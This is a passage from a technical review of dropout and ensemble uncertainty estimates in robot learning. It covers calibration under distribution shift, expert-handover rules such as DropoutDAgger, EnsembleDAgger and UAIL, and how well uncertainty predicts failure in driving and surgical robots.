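Suppose a driving network can steer by the painted lane markings or by the edge of the asphalt, and the two always agree in the training data. Networks with different random initial weights may come to rely on different cues. On a road without paint, their steering angles would then conflict, and the robot could call a human. If a single dropout network relies on the paint, most of its masked versions do too, so they may all make the same mistake, and the spread stays low. This is probably also why pooling different networks restored the widening for Djupskås and colleagues when adding masks to one network did not.

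The advantage of ensembles has limits. Five networks could all learn to steer by the paint, because ordinary training doesn't make them rely on different cues. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that ensembles lose some of their advantage once each member is properly calibrated, and that cheaper methods can recover much of the benefit. For a very large policy, even a second training run may be too expensive.

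### What dropout in the last layer cannot recover

Many of these experiments, including the rotated digit, Ray's comparison and the retinopathy study, used dropout only before the last layer. The features computed before dropout are then the same every time the network runs on a given image. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image share those features, dropout cannot distinguish them, however many times the network is run.

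If a grasping network has learned to ignore surface shine because it didn't matter for the dry cups in the demonstrations, a wet cup produces the same final features as a dry one, and softmax gives both the same confidence. Pearce and colleagues called this feature overlap. Dropout in earlier layers can help only if some masks let the shine affect the output. An ensemble has a better chance of detecting the difference, because each member learns its own features and one of them may respond to shine.

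Gillis and Trappenberg report a study by Brosse and colleagues (2020) that fits this account. Dropout in the last layer clearly improved on a single softmax output, but it gave only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or of an ensemble. Using dropout in more layers still doesn't guarantee an advantage over softmax. Oliveira and colleagues used it in both the convolutional and the later layers of their CIFAR-10 network and found no significant gain.

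Fixed features can also make it harder to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Toure and Stephens replaced between 10 and 50 percent of the training labels with random ones, which makes the data more ambiguous but ideally should not change mutual information. They then divided the percentage change in mutual information by the percentage change in measured ambiguity. This ratio was at most 0.04 when they trained a whole Bayesian network on CIFAR-10, but between 0.74 and 1.83 when they added a Bayesian last part to a frozen pretrained network, which means mutual information changed about as much as ambiguity did. None of the kinds of random weights they tried, including dropout, compensated for the frozen layers.

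### Calibration without a fixed frequency

AUROC measures only ranking, but an operator may also want the confidence to be calibrated in unfamiliar states. On familiar inputs, an engineer can check calibration and correct it. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, note that the calibration of dropout depends heavily on the drop rate, which ordinary training doesn't adjust. On an artificial dataset of two noisy circles, they searched for better settings, including the drop rate, using a loss that also took uncertainty into account. The expected calibration error fell from 7.2 to 3.4 percent. The test points came from the same circles as the training points, so this result doesn't show whether calibration would also improve on unfamiliar inputs.

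Calibration has no useful meaning for some unfamiliar inputs. If someone gives a digit classifier a picture of a shirt, every possible answer is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be 0. But with ten classes, the largest softmax output can't fall below 0.1, even after averaging dropout runs. The best the network can do is rank the shirt below real digits by giving it a lower confidence.

A robot can still succeed or fail at lifting a cup in an unfamiliar state, but its success rate across such states depends on how often it meets each one, which the training data don't determine. Suppose a policy has a confidence of 0.7 both when the table has a new cloth and when the cup is wet, but succeeds 95 percent of the time with the new cloth and 20 percent of the time with the wet cup. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated if new cloths are twice as common as wet cups. If new cloths are four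 times as common, the success rate is 80 percent. If wet cups are four times as common, it is 35 percent, even though the policy and its confidence in each situation are the same.

More elaborate methods have the same problem. Conformal prediction, for example, turns a network's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this guarantee holds only if new inputs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration examples, and a shift in the inputs breaks that condition.

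A claim that confidence is calibrated under shift is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the shift. An engineer can dim the lights by known amounts, let the robot attempt the task at each level, and compare its confidence with its success rate. If the two agree, the confidence is calibrated for dim light in that room, but it may still be far too high if the robot has to handle a wet cup.

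## Handover rules that use dropout in imitation learning

Robotics researchers first used dropout spread to decide who controls a robot while the robot was still learning. DAgger collects an expert's labels in the states a partly trained policy reaches, so the policy has to control the robot some of the time, and its actions can damage the robot. At every time step, the training software must choose between the policy's action and the expert's. Some rules for this choice also work on a trained robot that calls a human for help, but others don't because they compare the policy's action with the one the expert would have taken.

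### Leaving the choice to chance

In the original DAgger, the expert controls the robot at each step of training round i with probability βᵢ, and the policy controls it otherwise. The expert labels every state the robot visits, whoever is in control. Usually β is 1 in the first round, so that round consists of ordinary demonstrations, and β falls in later rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. More data did not reduce the policy's falls when the human expert drove every lap, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. The policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each when it drove every lap after the first.

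Leaving the expert some control can also make the data more varied. In a Super Mario game, the early policies often got stuck against an obstacle, so the collected data repeated the same situation. Halving β each round, instead of setting it to 0 after the first, increased the average distance per stage slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed the character and led it to more useful states.

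Falling off a track in a game is harmless, but a real car needs a better rule than random switching, which may give the policy control next to a wall and take it away on an empty road. Random switching is also hard on human experts. Kelly and colleagues point out that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. If the car responds to the driver only some of the time, the controls seem to lag, and the driver may overcorrect, which makes the recorded labels worse. In their simulated driving task, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the human had less control, and they suspect this effect was the cause.

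### SafeDAgger and distance from the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, replaced the coin toss with a comparison. In their method, SafeDAgger, the policy may act only if its action is close to the expert's:

‖a_policy − a_expert‖² ≤ τ

The experiments used a racing simulator in which the steering command runs from −1 to 1. With τ set to 0.0025, the policy's command could differ from the expert's by at most 0.05. After the first round of training, about 78 percent of the examples met this condition.

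Taken literally, the rule requires an expert action at every step. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict whether the distance would exceed τ. Once trained, it can run without an expert. Its inputs are features from inside the driving network, and its last layer is a softmax over two options, safe and unsafe. This softmax output is a more useful handover signal than an ordinary policy's because it estimates how likely the driving policy is to deviate from the expert, rather than how often demonstrators chose an action.

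On three test tracks, a driving policy trained only on demonstrations drove perfectly when the safety policy could return control to the expert. The expert was a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal state, and it drove 7.11 percent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 percent in traffic. Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend when they trained a safety policy to predict deviations one second ahead, and a human driver would need at least that much warning.

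The safety policy is an ordinary classifier, so it isn't guaranteed to output "unsafe" in a situation unlike its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) raises this objection to learned safety predictors in general. SafeDAgger's safety policy also depends on the driving network's features, so if those features make an unfamiliar scene look like a familiar one, the safety policy can't tell them apart either.

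### DropoutDAgger step by step

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, object to using a single distance everywhere. A steering error that is harmless in the middle of an empty road may cause a crash beside a wall, so one value of τ is too strict in some places and too loose in others. They wanted a rule that also took account of how familiar the state was, and used dropout to measure this. At each time step, DropoutDAgger works as follows:

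1. The policy network runs N times on the current observation with different units switched off, which gives N actions.
2. The expert gives its own action for the same state.
3. The software calculates the share of the N actions that lie within a distance τ of the expert's:

   p̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[‖a_expert − aⱼ‖ ≤ τ]

   where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
4. If p̂ is at least a chosen value p, the robot carries out the average of all N actions. Otherwise it carries out the expert's action.

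Suppose N is 10, τ is 0.3 and p is 0.6, and seven of the ten actions lie within 0.3 of the expert's. Then p̂ is 0.7, which exceeds 0.6, so the policy acts. The robot carries out the average of all ten actions, including the three outliers.

The table compares this case with two others, using invented steering commands. The expert's command is 0.5 in all three. The last column shows the choice under the plain distance rule, applied to the average with the same τ.

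| Ten dropout runs | Average | Actions within 0.3 | DropoutDAgger | Distance rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.635 | 7 | Policy acts | Policy acts |
| Five at −0.1 and five at 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | Expert acts | Policy acts |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Expert acts | Expert acts |

Dropout matters only in the middle row. The average of the runs matches the expert's command exactly there, but only because half of them steer far to one side of it and half far to the other. In the bottom row, all runs give the same wrong command, so the expert still takes over. The share p̂ therefore depends on both the spread of the runs and their distance from the expert's command, and a low value doesn't show which of them caused the handover.

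At certain settings, DropoutDAgger behaves like simpler methods. With a drop rate of 0, all runs are identical, so it reduces to the distance rule. With τ at 0, the expert almost always acts, as in behavior cloning. With p at 0, the policy always acts and the expert only supplies labels.

With few masks, chance affects the outcome too. If 70 percent of all possible masks would give an action close enough to the expert's, ten random masks still give fewer than six such actions about 15 percent of the time. With 100 masks, fewer than 60 such actions occur about 1 percent of the time. Menda and colleagues do not state how many masks they used.

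### The HalfCheetah and lidar experiments

Menda and colleagues tested DropoutDAgger on two simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged figure must run as far as possible, and its policy maps 20 measurements to six continuous actions. The expert was a neural network already trained by reinforcement learning. The policy was a small network with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and a drop rate of 0.05. They used a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings, to select τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6 for DropoutDAgger and τ = 0.6 for the plain distance rule.

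The DropoutDAgger paper measured safety as the average total reward that the policy and expert earned together over 50 episodes. A method counted as safe if this reward matched what the expert earned alone. The paper measured learning by the reward the policy earned without the expert. DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the policy act without reducing the joint reward, and its policy learned about as fast as those of the other DAgger variants. With noise added to the policy's observations, every method learned less well, but DropoutDAgger maintained its joint reward.

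The other task was to steer a car out of a room using noisy distance measurements along 100 directions. The expert program knew the car's exact position. DropoutDAgger again matched the expert's joint reward and also produced the best policy. The plain distance rule was equally safe here, but its policy learned less. The joint reward stayed perfect at all the other settings of τ, p and the drop rate that Menda and colleagues tried, but stricter settings slowed learning to the level of behavior cloning.

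This is encouraging evidence that the rule helps training, but reward is a weak measure of safety. A rule that never let the policy act would get a perfect safety score by definition. In HalfCheetah, the distance rule used a τ twice as large as DropoutDAgger's, so part of DropoutDAgger's advantage may come from its stricter distance limit rather than from dropout. A better test would compare rules that give the policy control equally often.

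A bigger problem for a deployed robot is that DropoutDAgger needs the expert's action at every step, even when the policy ends up in control. This is no burden when the expert is a program, but a human driver would have to steer constantly while their steering mostly had no effect on the car, which is the situation Kelly and colleagues warn about. The rule can therefore govern training, but a robot working alone can't use it to decide when to call someone.

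### Separating doubt from discrepancy

A year later, *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) split the combined test into two. The policy is now an ensemble, and it may act only if it passes both:

- discrepancy: ‖average action − a_expert‖² ≤ τ
- doubt: variance of the ensemble's actions ≤ χ

Only the discrepancy test needs the expert's action, so a robot could use the doubt test, a threshold on spread, on its own. The doubt test assumes that experts avoid danger, so unfamiliar states tend to be dangerous.

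Menda and colleagues compared the two tests, each used alone, on a simulated pendulum that the policy had to balance upright. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted τ and χ in each round so that the policy could act in the same fraction of states under either test. Under the doubt test, it could act mainly near states the expert had labelled. Under the discrepancy test, it could also act in scattered states where it happened to agree with the expert (the table's middle row), and some of these were dangerous.

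The pendulum test was repeated 30 times over six rounds with fixed thresholds. The doubt test had no failures, while the discrepancy test had some at both thresholds tried. However, the discrepancy test let the policy act in many times more states, which could explain some of the difference.

The comparison in HalfCheetah was better controlled because it covered five thresholds for each test. For the same loss of joint reward, the doubt test produced better policies than the discrepancy test. Using both tests always made the combined system more cautious, but it improved the policy at only one of the five settings, and only slightly. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the doubt test, which doesn't need an expert.

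Kelly and colleagues provide more direct evidence that ensemble doubt is related to failure. They started the finished policy in simulated states above and below the threshold they had derived from drivers' interventions, all drawn from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds. The policy collided 0.6 times per kilometer when it started below the threshold and 7.5 times when it started above it. It left the road 0.6 and 12.1 times per kilometer, respectively. Their risk map marked some dangerous areas as safe when they tripled the threshold and was too cautious when they cut it to a third.

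Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats familiar states as safe. In some tasks the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal, as a driver does in a narrow gateway. These states are familiar, so the measured uncertainty is low even though a small error would cause a crash. The discrepancy test would detect the error, but only while an expert is supplying actions.

Later researchers still use EnsembleDAgger as a baseline, but the human's role varies. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes it as requiring an expert action at every step, which has the advantage that nobody has to start acting suddenly when control switches. In the hardware experiments of *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a person takes over by remote control only after the robot decides it needs help. Since the person gives no actions beforehand, only the robot's uncertainty seems to be available to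 trigger the request.

### Why an ensemble replaced dropout

An appendix to *EnsembleDAgger* explains the change from dropout to an ensemble. Menda and colleagues fitted several models to eight points from the curve sin(πx) + 0.2 sin(4πx) and compared their uncertainty with that of a Gaussian process. The models included an ensemble of ten ordinary networks and a dropout network with a drop rate of 0.25. Judging by eye, they found that the ensemble's uncertainty was more like the Gaussian process's.

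Menda and colleagues note that each network in the ensemble trained for 300 passes through the data, while the dropout network needed 2,400. The ensemble had ten networks, so dropout required slightly less training overall, 2,400 passes against 3,000. The curve had no noise, which they say may hide the advantages of dropout. They also rescaled each model's uncertainty so that its total matched that of the Gaussian process, which is reasonable for comparing shapes but removes any difference in overall size.

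This was a sensible way to choose a method for further experiments, but eight points on a curve are little evidence of how a method will work on robots. *EnsembleDAgger* does not test DropoutDAgger on the pendulum or in HalfCheetah, so its results do not show that the new rule is safer than DropoutDAgger's.

### A threshold learned from near-failures

*Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018) describes a policy that keeps control until its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, when a conventional controller takes over. This rule drops the comparison with the expert. The uncertainty combines the spread of outputs across dropout runs with a noise estimate that the network learns to output. Concrete Dropout sets each layer's drop rate during training.

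Lee and colleagues set the threshold with a search called the cross-entropy method. The software draws candidate thresholds from a Gaussian distribution, tries each in a simulated run, fits a new Gaussian to those that earned the most reward, and repeats the process. If the reward depended only on success, the search would produce a threshold of 0, because the expert controller is better at the task than the policy. Lee and colleagues therefore add 1 point for every step the policy stays in control after something unusual happens. A successful run earns a further T points, where T is the maximum number of steps.

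Suppose T is 100 and an unfamiliar obstacle appears at step 40. If the controller takes over at step 45 and avoids the obstacle, the run earns 5 points for the policy's steps and 100 for success. A successful takeover at step 55 earns 115. If the controller takes over at step 70 and the car crashes, the run earns 30. The reward therefore favors the latest handover from which the controller can still recover. In the experiments, the learned thresholds lay between those that led to success and those that led to failure.

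A threshold this close to the limit is risky when the expert is a person. The controller recalculated its plan 40 to 60 times per second and, in the cart-pole task, knew the exact state of the system. A driver who has to look up and understand the situation needs longer, so a handover just early enough for the controller would be too late for the driver. An engineer could add human reaction time to the simulated runs, which would push the search toward a lower threshold.

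The search also doesn't count false alarms on ordinary roads. In each run, the policy keeps control until the unusual event happens, and the software applies the threshold only after that. A threshold chosen this way could be low enough to trigger handovers all along a familiar route.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, and the disturbance was a sudden drop in the cart's mass from 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. In a second version, the policy received grayscale images, and the disturbance was an object that had not appeared in training. Larger objects produced more uncertainty. With color images, the uncertainty was extremely sensitive to the object's color, which suggests it may be a poor measure of danger.

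The other system was a one-fifth-scale rally car that drove at 5 meters per second and steered using a single camera. When an unfamiliar obstacle came into view, the uncertainty rose, and the controller took over in time to avoid it. But Lee and colleagues write that the uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". They also note that running the dropout samples in parallel, which would save time, is difficult for networks with many weights.

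### Handing over to human drivers

Human drivers took over in the experiments of Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*. Their method, UAIL, uses a network that steers a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The network had trained on two hours of human driving in a simulated town. For each camera image it ran 20 times with dropout, and the software sorted the resulting steering commands into bins. The uncertainty score is

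U = (TD · H · VR + λ · SD)²

Here H is the entropy of the binned commands, VR is the share of runs outside the most common bin, and SD is the average distance from that bin. TD measures how much the distribution of commands has changed since the previous step, and λ is a weight. The software calculates a similar score for the throttle and adds 0.6 times its value. If the sum over the last few steps exceeds a threshold, the human drives.

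The score depends both on how much the runs disagree and on how their outputs change between steps. If the runs scatter widely but in the same way at two successive steps, TD is 0 and only the SD term remains. Cui and colleagues designed the formula by trial and error because the separate measures were noisy, and they say the best form may depend on the task and the network.

In a second town that was absent from training, the score predicted infractions, such as collisions or crossing into the opposite lane, better than the plain dispersion of the steering or throttle commands did. This held whether warnings were counted up to 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. The test routes were deliberately chosen so that the network had at least one infraction on each, which made infractions common enough to study. The result therefore does not show how often the score would give false alarms on routes the network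 can handle.

The score was also only slightly higher in unfamiliar surroundings. It averaged 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in the new one, and 0.791 in familiar weather compared with 0.815 in unfamiliar weather. The planned maneuver made a larger difference. In the training town, with familiar weather and other traffic, the median was 0.717 for driving straight through an intersection and 0.854 for turning right. With a single threshold for all maneuvers, the car would request help on familiar right turns before it did so on an unfamiliar straight road. Cui and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each maneuver.

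Twelve people then drove the simulated car while the software collected new training data in three ways, for two hours each. The first was random switching, in which the network had control 40 percent of the time. The second added random noise to the steering. In the third, UAIL decided when the human drove. The table gives the infraction rate during data collection and the success rate of the retrained network at intersections.

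| Data collection | Infraction rate | Success, training town | Success, new town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random switching | 20.05% | 58% | 44% |
| Steering noise | 19.54% | 73% | 51% |
| UAIL | 13.83% | 74% | 61% |

UAIL had the fewest infractions and produced the best network, although in the training town it beat steering noise by only one percentage point. The lower infraction rate doesn't prove that UAIL called the humans at the right moments, because Cui and colleagues do not report how much of the time humans drove. More human driving would reduce infractions even if the calls came at random.

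The drivers did not find any condition significantly harder than the others, but their opinions of UAIL split into two groups. Cui and colleagues want to investigate this split further. The computer ran both the simulator and the driving network, so it processed only about three images per second, which is too slow for a real car at normal speed.

Dropout can also guide human help after an episode has failed. *VR-DAgger* (2026) runs a policy for a robot hand ten times with dropout at each step of an episode. If the episode fails, the software finds the most uncertain segment and shows it to a person, who demonstrates a correction in virtual reality without having to watch the whole recording. This task is easier than live handover because the software starts from a known failure and only has to find where it happened.

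### Slowing down instead of calling

A robot can also respond to uncertainty without involving anyone. Kahn and colleagues built small vehicles that slowed down when they were unsure. The vehicles learned by reinforcement learning, with a network that predicted from a camera image and a planned movement whether a collision would follow. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers trained several copies of the network on random resamples of the data, a technique called bootstrapping, and ran each copy with dropout. If the logit has mean m and standard deviation s over all these runs, the cautious estimate of the collision probability is

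1 / (1 + exp(−(m + λs)))

where λ sets how cautious the robot is. The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the speed and adds the result to the cost of a movement, so it accepts an uncertain route only at low speed.

For example, let m be −4 and λ be 1. If s is 0.5, the estimated risk is 0.03. If s is 3, it is 0.27, about nine times as high. Because the collision cost grows with the square of the speed, the robot would have to slow to about a third of its speed to keep that cost the same.

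Kahn and colleagues measure the spread of the logits because the spread of the probabilities can hide disagreement. Logits of −10 and −5 are far apart, but they give probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.007, which look almost equal. Similarly, if the probabilities from a policy with a softmax output are all close to 0 or 1, the logits may differ considerably between dropout runs without much effect on the spread of the probabilities.

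Their simulation included a control that the handover studies lack. A larger risk estimate makes a robot slower everywhere, which might reduce crashes even if the uncertainty is uninformative. To check this, they replaced the uncertainty term λs with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made a simulated quadrotor no safer and hurt its performance. A constant of 100 made it much safer, but it made little progress on its task. The measured uncertainty gave a better balance between safety and speed, so it did carry information about where caution was needed.

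On real vehicles, the benefit was smaller or came with a drawback. A radio-controlled car had 13 percent fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 meters per second, with about the same final performance, but each experiment had only two repetitions. A real quadrotor crashed much less often but took longer to approach its target speed. Kahn and colleagues combined dropout with bootstrapping because, they say, dropout alone underestimates uncertainty and a robot has time for only a few bootstrapped networks. These results therefore don't show how much dropout contributed.

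### Missing comparisons

The table lists what each rule measures, whether it needs the expert's action to make a decision, and who took over in the experiments.

| Method | Signal | Needs the expert's action | Who took over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted distance from the expert | Only in training | Rule-based program |
| DropoutDAgger | Share of dropout runs near the expert | Yes | Trained network or program |
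| EnsembleDAgger | Ensemble variance and distance from the expert | For one of two tests | Trained network or program |
| Lee and colleagues | Dropout spread and predicted noise | No | Conventional controller |
| UAIL | Dropout spread and its change over time | No | Human drivers |
| Kahn and colleagues | Spread over bootstrapped networks and dropout | No | Nobody |

These studies are fair evidence that spread is useful for deciding who should act. Rules based on it performed better than random choice, distance from the expert or uniform caution on tasks including running, driving and flying. But the evidence for dropout specifically comes almost entirely from simulation, and only UAIL handed control to people.

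None of the studies compares dropout with the softmax output of the same policy, mainly because the policies had continuous actions and so no softmax over them. An experimenter could make this comparison by dividing the steering range into bins and training a policy to choose among them. Without such a test, the success of DropoutDAgger or UAIL is not a reason to prefer dropout to softmax, since softmax might have triggered the same handovers from a single run of the policy. SafeDAgger's safety policy used a softmax, and it kept the car on the track while the expert drove about a tenth of the time or less. None of the later studies tested a dropout rule against that policy with the same tracks and the same share of expert control.

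Dropout and ensembles also need to be compared on the same robot task, with the same number of handovers. A robot that hands over equally often but at random times would be a useful baseline. If dropout did no better, its benefit would come only from having the expert in control more of the time. ThriftyDAgger, a later method, also estimates the chance that the task will succeed, which none of these spread-based rules does.

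Finally, most of these experiments score only the combined system, so they don't show how many of the handovers were false alarms.

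## Whether uncertainty about an action predicts task failure

Any handover rule based on spread depends on the fourth premise, that high spread means the policy is likely to fail the task. Current work still builds on this premise; for example, *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses epistemic uncertainty to detect failures of pretrained robot policies. But spread describes a single action, while a task's outcome depends on a long series of actions and on how precise each one has to be.

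### Four combinations of spread and outcome

The table gives a robot example for each combination of spread and outcome.

| | The task succeeds | The task fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low spread | A robot lifts a cup from a spot where many demonstrations began. | Someone has knocked the camera, and every dropout run reaches for a point 3 centimeters beside the cup. |
| High spread | A car meets an obstacle that it can pass on either side, and takes one of them. | A robot has pushed a cube off center and turned it to an angle absent from the training data. |

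A threshold on spread correctly classifies the correctly placed cup and the cube, but it causes a false alarm at the obstacle and misses the failure with the knocked camera. In the camera case, all the runs start from the same misleading image and produce the same wrong point, so more runs would not reveal the error.

The obstacle is less simple than the table suggests. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, use this example to warn against steering by the average of left and right. What high or low spread means there depends on how the policy arrives at a single action:

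- If each dropout run picks a side and the car keeps to one of them, the spread is high and the car is safe.
- If the car steers by the average of those runs, the spread is high and the car crashes.
- If the policy already learned the average in training, every run steers straight ahead, so the spread is low and the car crashes.

The same obstacle can therefore lead to a false alarm, a correct warning or a missed failure. How often each occurs depends on the robot and the task, and has to be measured.

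### Dropout and ensembles on the surgical robot

Thompson and colleagues compared dropout with a deep ensemble on their surgical robot. For dropout, they trained versions of DeformerNet that switched off 25, 50 or 75 percent of the units in the last layer, and averaged 100 outputs to get each movement. On familiar tissue tasks, the dropout policy failed all 10 trials, while the five-network ensemble succeeded in all 20 of its trials. They used only the ensemble in the rest of their experiments.

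They therefore never tested dropout as a handover trigger on the robot. They say in their abstract that ensembles gave a stronger signal of success or failure, but the robot trials can't show this, because a policy that always failed had no successes to compare with its failures.

Thompson and colleagues blame the use of dropout at run time, but they don't report running the same trained networks with dropout switched off, so training with so much dropout may be the cause instead. Their drop rates were high. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, found that driving networks with drop rates above 40 percent couldn't complete a lap, and their best failure predictors based on dropout used only 5 percent. The surgical result is a good reason to avoid high drop rates in DeformerNet, but it is weak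 evidence about low ones. An engineer could also move the robot using a run of the network without dropout, and use the dropout runs only to measure spread.

The ensemble's disagreement wasn't a good signal in its raw form either. Let pᵢ be the change in position that network i proposes and p the average of the five proposals. The positional variance is

V = (1/5) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p‖²

In 30 trials, the variance V had similar distributions in successful and failed runs, with KL divergences of 0.357 for position and 0.507 for rotation. The change in variance over the first step, V₁ − V₀, separated the two groups much better, with KL divergences of 3.107 for position and 4.078 for rotation.

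In an invented example, V falls from 0.50 to 0.10 in one run and from 0.20 to 0.10 in another, so the changes are −0.40 and −0.10. The threshold for position was −0.310, so the robot requests help only in the second run, where V falls by less than 0.310. A threshold on V itself would flag the first run before the robot moves, but couldn't distinguish the two runs after the first step.

Thompson and colleagues don't explain why the change works better. Perhaps a good first pull brings the tissue closer to its target shape, so all five networks then propose smaller movements and differ less. In that case, the score would measure progress more than lack of training data. Using the change also has a drawback, since the robot must pull the tissue once before it can request help.

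This pattern appeared in the same 30 trials used to set the threshold, so the 40 later trials are the better test. The table shows the results for the positional threshold.

| | Robot requested help | Robot did not request help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would have failed alone | 19 | 2 |
| Would have succeeded alone | 4 | 15 |

If the 23 requests had come at random, about nine failures would have occurred in the other 17 runs. Only two did, so the score helped predict failure. Its reliability is less certain, because with 2 misses in 21 failures, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent.

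Thompson and colleagues also report that the robot could work autonomously in about 78.9 percent of the trials, which is 15 of the 19 trials that needed no help. The robot did not request help in 17 of all 40 trials (42.5 percent), and 2 of those 17 failed.

The rotation threshold also missed two failures, but it caused eight false alarms instead of four. In the ten trials of the two-armed task, however, it led to only one request, which was necessary, while the position threshold led to seven. Those trials included only one failure, so this is weak evidence for rotation, but it suggests that the better signal can vary by task.

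### Dropout as a crash warning

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested dropout as a predictor of failure. They trained two networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. One predicted a continuous steering angle, and the other chose among 200 intervals of 0.25 degrees. Both ran 128 times per image.

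The first test used 200 hand-labelled images. A predicted angle counted as unsafe if a straight line in that direction, about three seconds of travel long, left the road. The variance of the continuous angle had an AUROC of 0.64 for detecting unsafe predictions, only slightly better than guessing. For the network with discrete angles, mutual information did best, with an AUROC of 0.77.

Predictive entropy did worse than mutual information here, the reverse of the dropout result in the retinopathy study. The narrow intervals may explain this. Steering 2 degrees is usually as good as steering 2.25, so the network may divide its probability among several neighboring intervals even on an easy road. This spread raises predictive entropy, but the calculation of mutual information largely subtracts it.

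The labels describe single actions, and a car that steers badly for a moment can still correct itself. Michelmore and colleagues therefore also measured uncertainty before actual crashes. It predicted crashes best about three seconds ahead, when a threshold on mutual information detected 73 percent of crashes and gave false alarms for 28 percent of normal driving moments. These rates are probably optimistic, because they chose the threshold using the same data. The simulator sent about six images per second, so a car that checked every image would give about 100 false alarms per minute of normal driving, although many would come in clusters. That is far too many for a driver, even if the score could be useful as one input to a better rule.

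Michelmore and colleagues could also have used the network with discrete angles to compare dropout with softmax directly, which the imitation-learning studies did not do. They dismissed the ordinary softmax output on theoretical grounds and did not measure how well it predicted crashes. The AUROC of 0.77 shows that dropout provides useful information about unsafe steering, but not that it provides more than a single run would.

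Grewal and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles on 265 failures from earlier driving simulations. Rain, snow, fog or darkness caused some of the failures, and deliberately faulty networks driving in sunshine caused others. The researchers set every threshold using only normal driving, so this required no examples of failure. They also tested SelfOracle, which compresses and reconstructs each camera image and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of trouble. The table gives averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

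| Method | Warnings that were correct | Failures with a warning | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 12.8 ms |

Dropout detected nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but it raised about 17 false alarms for every 10 correct warnings. The five-network ensemble was also faster, because it needed 5 runs per image instead of 32. On a combined score that gives more weight to detecting failures than to avoiding false alarms, dropout got 76 and SelfOracle 75, although SelfOracle doesn't use the driving network. Dropout detected 98 percent of failures one second before they happened and 83 percent three seconds before.

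Grewal and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by running newly trained networks on images from the earlier simulations, so these networks were not the ones driving when the car failed. Their method tests whether uncertainty can identify dangerous scenes, but handover requires predicting when the policy in control is about to fail.

In the 2019 study, Michelmore and colleagues built a complete handover rule. They repeatedly sampled the weights of a Bayesian driving network and calculated the share of sampled networks whose steering was close to the action the car was about to take. This resembles the share in DropoutDAgger, but it needs no expert because it uses the policy's own action as the reference. If the share fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. If it fell below 0.6, the car braked and told the operator to take control. The car also slowed down when mutual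 information was high.

In an unfamiliar scene with a parked car ahead, this rule raised the probability of staying safe from 0.00 to 0.90. In the training scene, the car stayed safe and never requested a human. These results come from variational inference, so they don't show what the rule would achieve with dropout. A car that stopped in time also counted as safe, whether or not a human could then take over successfully.

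The statistical guarantee in the title concerns the number of samples. To estimate a probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of a larger error, it is enough to take

n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²)

samples. With both θ and γ at 0.05, this means 738 runs for a single image. The guarantee covers the error from using a limited number of sampled networks. If all the networks share the same misreading of the scene, their agreement can be measured very accurately and still be misleading.

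Michelmore and colleagues tested a dropout controller on a roundabout, without the handover rule. It was the only one of three controllers with a perfect safety score in the training weather, but it failed badly in rain, and its overall score fell to 0.58. They did not check whether its uncertainty rose before those failures, which would have helped test the fourth premise.

### A robot arm that backs up when uncertain

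Hung, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective Visuomotor Control*, applied dropout to a policy controlling a simulated robot arm. The arm had to push a cube onto a target, place a cube on a target, or pick up a stick and touch a target with it. The policy had one or two dropout layers near its output, with drop rates learned by Concrete Dropout, and ran 50 times per step. In the placing task, the version with two dropout layers succeeded in 69 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for a similar network without dropout.

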